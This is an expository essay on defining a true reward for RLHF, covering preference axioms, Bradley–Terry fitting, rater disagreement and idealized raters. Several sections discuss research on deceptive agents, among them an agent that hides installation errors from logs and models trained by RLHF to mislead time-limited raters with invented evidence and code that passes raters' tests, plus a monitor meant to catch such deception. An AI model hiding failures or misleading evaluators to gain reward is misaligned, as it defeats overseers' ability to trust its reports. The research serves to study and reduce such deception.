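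Most of these limits disappear when a reward model scores a whole chatbot reply, because the reward can then depend on whether the spelling is consistent or whether the last paragraph includes something promised in the first. This case requires only the four original axioms. The limits return when an agent receives a Markov reward at each of the hundreds of steps it takes to book a trip or edit a codebase.

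One remedy is to let the reward depend on the relevant past, such as whether the user approved the deletion. Another is to score the whole transcript at the end. If the task has a finite number of possible histories, each history can count as a state, and Theorem 1 applies again. But the number of histories grows very quickly with length, and Abel and colleagues doubt that it is reasonable to learn rewards over whole histories. Scoring whole transcripts also cannot capture a preference for a chatbot that tells different people different stories, because that preference concerns many conversations together and violates independence.

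### Values that resist a single number

Critics of RLHF dispute completeness more than any other axiom. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people hold several values with no fixed rate of exchange between them. Its example is a choice between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a materially secure one with no political freedom. A person may find neither option better without finding them equal. The paper cites experiments that found such gaps in people's preferences, and concludes that a utility function can at best approximate those preferences.

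They also deny that rationality requires completeness. The usual argument for completeness is that someone with incomplete preferences can be led into a loss. Suppose a traveller holds a ticket to Lisbon with a free dinner. She has no preference between that and a ticket to Barcelona, so she swaps. She also has no preference between Barcelona and Lisbon without the dinner, so she swaps again and has lost the dinner. They reply that she can avoid this by never accepting an option worse than one she has already turned down, and that she doesn't need a complete ranking to follow this rule.

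The economist Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that the completeness axiom is "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (quoted in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, 2021). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps in their preferences without contradiction.

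RLHF data hide these gaps because raters normally have to choose one of the two answers, as Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) observe in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*. They prove that someone who must choose between incomparable answers will look only imperfectly rational, because she may choose differently each time.

The test-result example shows how this can distort a reward. Suppose raters compare each of the three pairs equally often. They split evenly between the gentle answer and either blunt version, but always choose the corrected blunt version over the original. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives the corrected version a reward of about 0.76, the gentle answer 0 and the original −0.76. It therefore predicts that raters will choose the corrected version over the gentle answer 68% of the time, although they have no preference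 between the two. If a policy starts out giving those two answers equally often, optimizing it with τ = 0.25 makes it give the corrected version 95% of the time.

Wang agrees that recorded choices are ambiguous. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may prefer it, may have picked arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. But he rejects Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' proposal to align AI systems with norms for their social role, such as those of a good assistant, because these norms can also conflict and produce the same hard choices. He also expects preference data to remain important, partly because the alternatives rely more on experts and are less democratic. He suggests an agent with several reward models that weigh the objectives slightly differently, which counts one option as better only when all the models agree.

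The dispute depends partly on what a hard choice is. Wang mentions a minority view that one option really is better, or the two really are equal, and the person doesn't know which is true. If so, the gaps are in the person's knowledge, and a complete R could still exist. On the majority view, more time or information would not necessarily produce an answer.

### A summary rather than a source

A reward can be useful without being the source of anyone's preferences. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem constructs numbers to match given preferences, so it doesn't imply that people consult those numbers when they choose. The Bradley–Terry model instead treats choices as noisy results of an existing reward. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the tendency to confuse these two interpretations. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) makes the same distinction about language models, arguing that a utility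 function can summarize a model's choices without identifying what inside the model produces them.

The hackability theorems need only the modest reading, in which R can be a bookkeeping device as long as its averages rank policies as the person would. People reason from kindness, honesty or duty and not from a score, but this does not refute Theorem 1. Ordinary lapses of judgment do not refute it either. Bowling and colleagues answer that objection by separating a goal from the behaviour of whoever pursues it. A missing preference is a more serious problem, because then there is no ranking for R to summarize.

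Zhi-Xuan and colleagues themselves accept rewards for narrow tasks such as planning a trip or solving maths homework, where people know how to trade time against comfort or correctness against length. Many RLHF comparisons are of this sort. But evidence that people's preferences are complete has to come from people, because a trained reward model gives a complete and transitive ranking however incoherent its raters were. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025), which works through the theorem in a proof-checking language, proves this for learned rewards.

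A small reversal also means less when R only approximates a person's preferences. If the error in R is larger than the difference in R between two policies, a proxy can be hackable with respect to R because it ranks them the opposite way, even though the person would rank them as the proxy does.

### Theorem 1 without the axioms

An impossibility proof that assumes R does not directly apply to preferences that violate the axioms. The proof of Theorem 1 moves two tied policies towards a third and relies on their staying tied, which amounts to assuming independence. The alternative proof in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* skips that step, so it might extend to some preferences that violate independence, as long as a smooth score still ranks the policies.

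The conclusion of Theorem 1 can fail when preferences are incomplete. *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) describes a common way to represent such preferences, as a set of utility functions. A person prefers one lottery to another when every function in the set gives the first a higher average. Suppose a person's set has two functions, one for thoroughness and one for kindness, and the proxy is their sum. If the person prefers one policy to another, the preferred policy is higher on both functions, so it also has a higher sum. The proxy therefore never reverses the person's preferences, but it is not equivalent to them, because it ranks many pairs of policies between which the person has no preference. Theorem 1 rules out this combination when there is a single non-trivial R and an open set of policies.

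That does not protect against a bad proxy. If a reward model also favours length, a policy can still raise its score by making answers longer, less thorough and less kind. But proving that such a proxy is hackable now requires a pair of policies that the person does rank, and no theorem about a single R guarantees that such a pair exists.

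## The raters' recorded choices as the true reward

The simplest definition of the true reward treats every choice a rater records as a real preference, even when the rater had none. R is then the reward function that would best fit an unlimited number of comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model, so it includes any mistake that raters make consistently.

### What the comparisons determine

If raters choose A over B a fraction p of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives

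r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p))

so how often one response wins against another fixes the difference between their rewards. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons reveal when raters really do choose this way. Some ambiguity remains, but none that affects which policy is best, so *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) concludes that such comparisons completely determine the optimal policy. For single responses, the only ambiguity is the constant for each prompt, which adds the same amount to the average reward of every policy. It therefore never changes how R ranks policies, and Theorem 1 can use R as it stands.

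The constant is harmless only if all the responses to a prompt share it. If raters compare A with B and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs, one can add 5 to the rewards of both A and B without changing the fit, so the comparisons can't determine whether B is better than C. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that the amount of data the fit needs depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses and how large the gaps between rewards are.

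*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) points out that real datasets typically contain only one comparison for each pair of responses. If a reward model were fit to a single choice of A over B, the best fit would make A's reward infinitely higher than B's. In practice, reward models give finite scores because one network has to fit many prompts and because developers limit how closely it fits each choice. For most responses, then, the reward comes mainly from choices that raters made about other responses.

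### Where the scale comes from

Theorem 1 depends on the spacing of rewards as well as their order, and only the noise in raters' choices reveals the spacing. Take the rewards 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 3 from the earlier example. Raters who always pick the better response would make identical choices under both. Raters who follow the Bradley–Terry model pick the top response over the middle one more often in the second case, so enough comparisons will distinguish the two cases. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove a general version of this result but warn that it depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

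*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives an example in which noiseless rankings can't determine which action an agent should take. The agent can choose a safe action that always earns 0 or another whose outcome is random. The rankings establish that winning is better than 0, but not how much better.

Comparisons cannot test the noise assumption either. *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) considers a variant without exponentials, in which the chance of choosing A over B is u(A) / (u(A) + u(B)). Rewards of 0, 1 and 2 under the usual formula give the same probabilities for every pair as rewards of 1, 2.7 and 7.4 under the variant, so comparison data cannot distinguish them. But the two scales rank policies differently. The earlier mixture of 40% top answers and 60% bottom ones is worse than always giving the middle answer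 on the first scale (0.8 against 1) and better on the second (3.6 against 2.7). So two candidates for the true reward can fit every recorded choice equally well and still be a hackable pair.

Zhao and colleagues also doubt that noise tracks the strength of a preference at all. Their main theorem concerns a model with m strategies for answering, which cannot always tell which strategy suits which question. Even with unlimited, noise-free comparisons, any training method will, for some true reward, produce a model worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as √m. These are worst cases built to defeat the method, but the researchers also tested a realistic one. For each of 50 reasoning questions, they took two correct answers, one of which included backtracking (going back to check or redo a step), and had Gemini 2.0 Pro stand in for a rater. It preferred the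 answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Backtracking loses most comparisons because it rarely helps on any one question, but it keeps the model from failing on the few questions where it matters. Zhao and colleagues suggest adding a small number of ratings on a real scale. In theory, a number that grows like (log m)² is enough to keep the model within a constant factor of the best achievable one.

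The scale also determines how a model should trade quality on one prompt against quality on another. If raters prefer a tidy paragraph to a clumsy one as consistently as they prefer a correct drug dose to a dangerous one, a change that tidies two paragraphs and makes one dose dangerous raises the average reward. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no method that uses only raters' choices can always find the model its developer would prefer, because the choices don't show how much each prompt matters.

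Their remedy is to ask raters how much they would pay to get the better response. They collected more than 25,000 such judgments, and the amounts clustered more tightly around the middle than the Bradley–Terry model implies. A model trained on the amounts predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices. The test favours the first model because it was trained on the same kind of label that the test uses, and the payments were hypothetical. Even so, the gap should have been small if how often raters chose a response were a good measure of how strongly they preferred it.

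### When raters differ

So far, all raters have shared the same reward R. Pooling choices from raters with different preferences breaks the Bradley–Terry model, even if each rater follows it. Pukdee and colleagues proved that fitting the model to these pooled choices gives the closest Bradley–Terry model, weighting each pair's error by how often raters compared that pair.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, describe the same fit in terms of win shares. If a response wins more often than the fitted rewards predict, raising its reward improves the fit, and if it wins less often, lowering it does. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win share therefore equals its actual one, apart from a small correction that keeps rewards finite. A higher reward always means a higher predicted share, so the fitted rewards rank responses by average win share.

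This ranking rule is the Borda count, a voting method. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning follows it whenever the model's input lacks something that affects the choices, if raters compare all pairs equally often. They call the missing information hidden context, which can be the rater's identity, mood or instructions.

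Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C, from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win share | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | 0 |

A majority of raters prefer A to B, but B gets the higher reward because raters always prefer it to C. The fitted rewards predict that raters will choose B over A 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. If the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, optimizing with τ = 0.1 produces B about 95% of the time.

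Whether that is a mistake depends on how much the raters care. If the 60% majority values A at 1 and B at 0.9, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0, B has the higher average reward, 0.94 to 0.6. If the majority values A at 1 and B at 0.1, while the minority values B at 1 and A at 0.9, A has the higher average, 0.96 to 0.46. The rankings are the same in both cases, and so are the recorded choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of the average rewards from such data.

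Noise within each rater's choices doesn't solve the problem. If two raters each choose A over B 60% of the time, both have a reward for A that is 0.41 higher than for B. If one instead chooses A 99% of the time and the other 21%, the pooled share is still 60%, but the average difference is 1.6, and it grows without limit as the first rater's share approaches 100%. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, two raters exist whose average reward is arbitrarily far from the algorithm's answer.

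Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less because most users mildly prefer that, even though the information matters far more to the low-income minority. Averaging rewards would protect those students, though the researchers warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences can also be dangerous. The fit does rank responses by their average reward if the differences among raters amount to noise that is independent and identically distributed across responses.

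Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie, so R can reflect their tactics rather than their actual preferences. If the 60% group in the example claims to rank C above B, B's average win share falls to 40% and C's rises to 50%, so A, at 60%, gets the highest reward.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average reward can be lost this way. They give each user a reward between 0 and 1 for every response, and a parameter β that sets how reliably choices follow rewards. In the worst case, when β is large, the best achievable average reward can be at least about β times the average under RLHF. If the policy must also stay close to the reference policy, this ratio can grow exponentially with β. More reliable users make the worst case worse because their choices contain less information about how strong their preferences are.

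### The same raters, a different reward

Borda count compares each response with the others in the dataset, so the fitted reward depends on which responses are included. Without C, the fit in the example would favour A, which beats B by 60 to 40. Adding C puts B ahead of A, although nobody ranks C first.

The fitted reward depends on the share of C too. Suppose developers draw the two responses in each comparison independently, with A and B equally common. When the other response is A or B, A wins 10 percentage points more often than B does (counting a response drawn against itself as half a win). When the other response is C, A wins 40 points less often than B. The two effects cancel when C makes up 20% of the responses, so the fitted reward favours A below that share and B above it.

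*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which half of the users value three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. The second response has the highest average value, 5, regardless of how developers sample the data. But raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% is enough to make the fitted model rank the first response above the second, even with unlimited data.

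They also tested how common such reversals might be, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated each political group's rewards from its answers, then varied how often each option would appear in comparisons. The Borda ranking could change for 306 questions (20%), and the top option for 136. In half of the 306, a moderate departure from equal sampling was enough to change the ranking. These are opinion questions with a few fixed options, so the rate for chatbot responses could be quite different.

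Near-duplicates have the same effect as oversampling. Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris, and simulated raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Romance got the highest average reward at first, but art did after they added near-copies of some descriptions. Their alternative gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, and its rewards hardly changed. They built the example to show the problem and do not estimate how often it arises in practice.

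Training changes what the model writes, so a new round of comparisons between its responses can produce a different R, even if the raters and their preferences stay the same. The theorems need a reward that doesn't change, and developers can get one by fixing a dataset in advance. But R then describes only those raters' choices among those responses, and a different sample from the same model could have produced a reward that is hackable with respect to R.

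### How often raters disagree

Raters disagree substantially in recent datasets. In *SocialArena* (2026), a test of language models' social intelligence, three people each assigned one of four labels to every comparison. All three agreed 39% of the time, exactly two agreed 53% of the time, and all three differed 8% of the time. Two raters picked at random would therefore agree on about 57% of comparisons, compared with 25% if they guessed randomly.

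Other papers report higher agreement. In *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data, human raters agreed on nearly 80% of 300 sampled pairs, compared with the 60–75% the paper cites as a benchmark. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that when people relabelled pairs that others had already checked, they matched the original labels 76% to 81% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable because the number of labels and the difficulty of the pairs differ.

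Only some of this disagreement concerns close calls. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset of 12,000 response pairs in which three to five people judged each pair. Even after setting aside cases in which raters had at most a slight preference, the paper found that raters disagreed about which response was better in 24% of all pairs.

Raters can disagree for different reasons and still have the same agreement rate. Two raters will agree 80% of the time if both favour the same response and each picks it 89% of the time, choosing the other only by mistake. They will also agree 80% of the time if 11% of people consistently prefer the other response. The Bradley–Terry model assigns a difference of about 2.1 points in both cases. That number might measure how much better the favoured response is if the disagreements are mistakes, but it measures only how many people prefer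 that response if they reflect opposing views.

### Modelling raters separately

Liu and colleagues describe a common way to handle differences between raters, in which each rater gets a reliability parameter β that multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula. A careless rater has a β near zero and so influences the fit less. Newer versions let β depend on the type of prompt or on the rater's background. All of them still assume a single R, so a rater who reliably wants something else looks like an unreliable judge of what everyone wants. Personalized reward models drop that assumption and let the reward itself depend on information about the rater.

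Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which needs no information about raters. It gives each response a range of possible rewards instead of one score, and a wide range suggests that something hidden affected the choices. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model trained on the mixture scored the harmful response above the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into misbehaving. Scoring each response by the low end of its range cut this to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%.

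Shirali and colleagues ask how little information about raters is enough to recover the average reward. Knowing that the same person made two of the choices allows a better approximation, because it shows how much preferences vary between people. The average can be recovered exactly if every type of rater judges every pair. If raters follow the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that they all choose A divided by the probability that they all choose B equals the exponential of their summed reward differences. In the earlier example, the 99% and 21% raters both choose A about 20.8% of the time and both choose B about 0.8% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio is 3.3, and half of that is the correct average, 1.6.

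This method discards every comparison on which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any objective that trains the policy directly on such data must also discard them to reach the right answer. In a simulation with three types who preferred long, short and medium-length text, the method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. Shirali and colleagues consider it more practical to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results.

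Training separate models also requires responses that bring out the differences between people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) found that different language models respond so similarly that even a mix of several models gives too little variation to learn how people differ on two of the main dimensions of global values. The paper introduces Community Alignment, a dataset of individual preferences from several countries, collected with a sampling method that makes the candidate responses more varied.

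If each rater has a separate reward, someone still has to choose the weights for combining them. Shirali and colleagues favour an equal average but call the choice a social and policy question, since a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Theorem 1 applies whatever the weights. If two raters' rewards are not equivalent, a combined reward cannot be equivalent to both, so unless one of the rewards is trivial, the combination is hackable with respect to at least one rater.

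## The judgment of a better-informed rater as the true reward

Treating raters' recorded choices as the truth makes every consistent mistake part of the true reward R. The obvious fix is to define R by what raters would choose if they saw everything relevant, had enough time and made no errors. Their actual choices are then only evidence about R.

### A rater who sees only the log

Leon Lang, Scott Emmons and colleagues formalized this idea in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. An agent passes through a sequence of states, and the true return is the total true reward of that sequence. The rater wants the right things but sees only observations, such as a log file. From each log, she forms a belief that gives a probability to each sequence that could have produced it. She then compares logs by their average true return under those beliefs, with the usual Bradley–Terry noise. Li, Liu and colleagues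 (2026) use the same setup in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* and state explicitly that the true return is an idealization, the score that an ideal evaluator would give after assessing everything the agent did.

If each sequence always produces the same log, ordinary RLHF with unlimited comparisons learns the return that the rater believes occurred, up to a constant. This apparent return is the proxy here, and it contains no error from limited data.

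In the paper's main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics cards. Stopping after the driver is worth 1, installing both is worth 11, and installing the driver but failing to install CUDA is worth −4. The agent can also discard error messages so that a failure doesn't appear in the log. A hidden failure is worth −5, because the user dislikes the concealment. If the log mentions only the driver, the agent may have stopped there or may have hidden a failure.

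Suppose the installation succeeds half the time, and a rater who sees the ambiguous log thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely. She values that log at −2, the average of 1 and −5.

| Plan | Average true return | Average apparent return |
|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA and show any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide any errors | 3 | 4.5 |
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |

RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide errors. The rater is already suspicious, and a little more suspicion would not help, because she values the ambiguous log above a visible failure unless she thinks a hidden failure is more than 83% likely.

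A rater who is too suspicious causes the opposite problem. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so that stopping is best, and the rater thinks a hidden failure is 90% likely when the log is ambiguous. Stopping then has an apparent return of −4.4, while trying and showing the errors has −2.5. The agent therefore tries the installation, which will probably fail, to show that it is hiding nothing, and the true return falls from 1 to −2.5.

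### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues measure the rater's mistakes with two quantities. The overestimation error of a sequence is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the reverse. Both are averaged over the sequences a policy produces. Compared with another policy, a policy shows

- deceptive inflation, if it has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return
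- overjustification, if it has a lower underestimation error and a lower true return.

Hiding the errors is an example of deceptive inflation, and making an attempt that is bound to fail is an example of overjustification. Neither definition mentions intent. The paper's everyday example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends a whole weekly meeting documenting last week's work, which leaves the adviser better informed but leaves no time to discuss what comes next.

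Their Theorem 4.5 compares a policy that has the highest true return with one that has the highest apparent return, which is the kind RLHF selects. If neither is best by the other standard, the second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The proof uses the fact that a policy's average apparent return minus its average true return equals its overestimation error minus its underestimation error. The RLHF policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly best one, so this difference is larger for it. Either its overestimation error is higher, so it shows deceptive inflation, or its underestimation error is lower, so it shows overjustification.

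Li and colleagues restate the result as an inequality in which the selected policy's extra evaluation error is at least as large as its loss in true return. In the first case, hiding errors raises evaluation error by 1.5 and lowers true return by 0.5.

The theorem's premise is a strong form of hackability, because the two rewards rank their respective optimal policies in opposite orders. The theorem identifies a kind of error but doesn't predict how often the premise holds or how much is lost. It also depends on the rater not knowing the policy. A rater who knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average return correctly even without a log. If she had known that the agent always tries CUDA and hides failures, she would have valued the ambiguous log at −5.

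### When the true return is recoverable

If the developers know the rater's beliefs exactly and take them into account, her choices determine only the average true return of each log under her beliefs. By Theorem 5.2 of *When Your AIs Deceive You*, unlimited comparisons determine the true return up to a constant, unless some change to the rewards cancels out in all of these averages. The paper calls the set of such changes the ambiguity.

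The CUDA example has a harmful ambiguity. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent was set to discard errors. If the rater considers the two cases equally likely, a reward of 11 for each fits her choices just as well as a reward of 1 for success without discarding errors and 21 for success with errors discarded. An agent trained on the second pair of rewards would again discard errors. A companion example, about installing the NumPy package, has no ambiguity. Two histories leave the same log there too, but their steps also occur in histories with distinctive logs, and the rater's comparisons of those histories determine the rewards.

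Lang and colleagues tested this with simulated raters in four settings. Ordinary RLHF chose the wrong policy in all four. A version that was given the rater's beliefs chose the right policy in three, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of those successes to luck, because the theory leaves an ambiguity in that setting. In the fourth setting, this version still chose a policy that hid the errors.

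Small errors in the assumed beliefs of a rater cause only small errors in the inferred return, provided the ambiguity is zero, but those beliefs are hard to know because people do not hold probabilities over thousands of lines of log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes a simpler measure for cases where the reward model understands the observations no better than the rater does, which is to train it only on what the rater saw. This at least prevents the reward model from attributing her judgments to things that were hidden from her.

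Li and colleagues instead add a monitor, a second model that reads the full record and earns reward for exposing deception. A fixed verifier checks each accusation and penalizes the agent for those it confirms. They prove that if the verifier is perfect and the penalty exceeds the gain from deception, every equilibrium is free of deception. The result still holds when the verifier makes moderate errors. In experiments with models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, the method reduced deception in role-playing tasks 26.0% better than the strongest alternative. The perfect verifier in the proof is an ideal judge, so anything unclear about that idea also makes the guarantee unclear.

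Seeing the whole interaction may also not be enough. *RLHS* (2025) distinguishes partial observation from misprediction, in which a person sees everything the system wrote but misjudges how acting on it will turn out. For example, a customer can read all of a shopping assistant's advice and still regret the purchase a month later. A fully informed rater would also need to know how the purchase turned out.

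### Raters with a time limit

Wen and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on real raters, using two tasks for which a better-informed judgment already existed. The first was QuALITY, a set of questions about passages averaging 5,000 tokens (word fragments). Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled the right answers, and the model picked one of two answers and argued for it. The second was APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each.

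They trained a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's votes in Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, and one trained on human judgments of arguments about QuALITY. For programming, the reward was passing the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

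Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, had three minutes per question with access to the passage, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program. They judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which, and they earned more money for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters accepted |
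|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments on the task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings. The raters spent about as long on the trained model's outputs as on the original's, so they were not putting in less effort. The trained model invented more convincing evidence and kept its arguments consistent. Its wrong programs were harder to read and often passed every test the rater wrote. When Wen and colleagues trained on the correct answers instead, accuracy rose and the model misled people far less often.

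Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious problems in a blog post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The reward models for the questions were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. The model in training was given a passage cut to about 480 tokens, and GPT-4o estimated that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. In their reruns of the original setup, the trained model gave the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

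They then repeated the Chatbot Arena setting with full passages, a newer model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the proxy reward rose. When they withheld the missing text again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall. They did not rerun the other two settings or the human study, and they accept that RLHF can in principle reward a model for misleading people.

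Wen and colleagues replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They wrote that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the judge because people short of time cannot check long documents, and because RL software commonly truncates text. But their human raters had the passage, and a judge that cannot see the source at all is a much weaker check than a hurried one. The human results still show that training against such a judge makes a model better at fooling people who can see the source, but they are poor evidence of how often well-built RLHF does the same.

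Other evidence is consistent with the original claim. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. On the Marketplace benchmark, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements).

### Telling mistakes from preferences

Wen and colleagues could count errors because the tasks had known answers. Without known answers, a developer cannot work out both what raters really want and where they make mistakes from their choices alone, however many there are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

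One way to model a person is with a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. Suppose a rater picks a fluent wrong answer over a clumsy right one. She may value correctness and have been fooled by the fluency, or she may value fluency and have chosen well. She might even value clumsiness and always pick the opposite of what she wants. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour regardless.

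So the evidence excludes no reward, and acting on a guess can lead to a large loss. Whatever policy an AI follows, there is a possible reward under which its loss, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, is at least half the worst loss possible. This is because the policy's losses under any reward and its negative add up to the whole range between the best and worst policies, so at least one of them must be half that range or more.

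The usual answer to such results is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Together these determine the behaviour, so their description can't be much shorter than a description of the behaviour. Three absurd explanations come close to that minimum: a person who wants nothing and acts by fixed rule, a perfectly rational person who wants to do exactly what she does, and a perfectly irrational person who wants the opposite. A sensible account of someone's values and biases contains more information, so it is longer. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds almost nothing to the length, so simplicity can't distinguish a person's values from their opposite. The argument is partly informal, because program length depends on the programming language.

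Identifying a person's mistakes requires an assumption about which behaviour counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption. More data cannot replace it, since their proof already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour. One such assumption, in the Bradley–Terry model, is that mistakes are random noise. Lang and colleagues make another when they treat the rater's beliefs as known. Wen and colleagues assume that the judgment of several people without a time limit takes precedence over that of one person with three minutes.

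Hardly anyone would object to that last assumption, and the theorem doesn't imply that they should. People often agree on when someone else is being irrational, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share normative assumptions. Defining R as the judgment of a better-informed rater turns one of these shared assumptions into a definition.

### Ideal advisors and debate

Philosophers have defined what is good for a person in the same way. On full-information accounts, as Norlin (1995) summarizes them, a person's good is what she would want for herself if she fully comprehended her situation and the ways her life might go, so her fully informed self is her ideal advisor. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces the approach to John Stuart Mill, who held that the better of two options is the one preferred by people fully acquainted with both. Sidgwick, Rawls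 and Harsanyi later developed or endorsed versions of it.

David Enoch asks why anyone should idealize a person's judgment at all. Replacing a watch's battery makes sense because the time does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Improving a person's judgment likewise seems to presuppose a correct answer that the judgment tracks. Sobel replies that information has another purpose, to make sure that a person's preference concerns the option as it really is. In an ice cream taste test, tasters cleanse their palates between flavours, even though each taster's favourite depends only on her own liking.

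In RLHF, a better-informed rater's judgment can either be evidence of the true reward R or define it. Whether Cyril Ramaphosa is president does not depend on any rater, so being better informed only makes her judgment more accurate, and R could be defined without her. For tone, or for how bluntly to deliver bad news, there may be no true reward beyond her informed preference.

Debate, a training method in which two models argue for different answers before a human judge, also relies on an idealized judgment. The hope is that the judge will recognize a flaw she could not have found alone once an opponent points it out. An analysis of debate can then define the correct answer as the one that wins when both sides argue as well as possible. The judge need not see everything herself, and in the debate experiments that Wen and colleagues cite, judges ruled on QuALITY questions without reading the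 whole passage. But this definition works only if the best arguments lead the judge to the truth, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

### The order of the arguments

A person cannot take in all information at once, and the order may affect what they come to value. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggests that two versions of the same person might read the same books and have the same experiences in a different order, and end up with different values. He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist might call this brainwashing before reading the novel, but afterward she would think it had opened her eyes. If no independent truth about values exists, nothing settles whether her ideal self should read it. We could ask what she would choose if idealized, but we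 would first have to decide how to idealize her.

The order of speeches and the number of rounds in a debate are choices of this kind. A judge may favour bluntness if she hears the strongest argument for it last, and gentleness if the order is reversed.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, give reason to expect this problem in ordinary rating. They cite sixty years of behavioural research in which people answer questions without holding an opinion, or construct one on the spot from the context. They find that this is common for the value judgments that matter most in alignment. In their analysis of RLHF data, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. If a rater had no preference to begin with, more information helps to create one rather than correcting her answer, and the order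 in which she receives it can affect the preference she forms.

One reply is to vary the order, as Sobel does with the flavours in his taste test. This removes the effect of order if the person has a stable liking. Carlsmith notes that different procedures might converge once the person has had enough time, though he treats this as a hope. He also considers accepting some indeterminacy. The word "bald" has no exact boundary, yet some people are plainly bald. Similarly, few of a person's possible ideal selves would want to fill the universe with helium.

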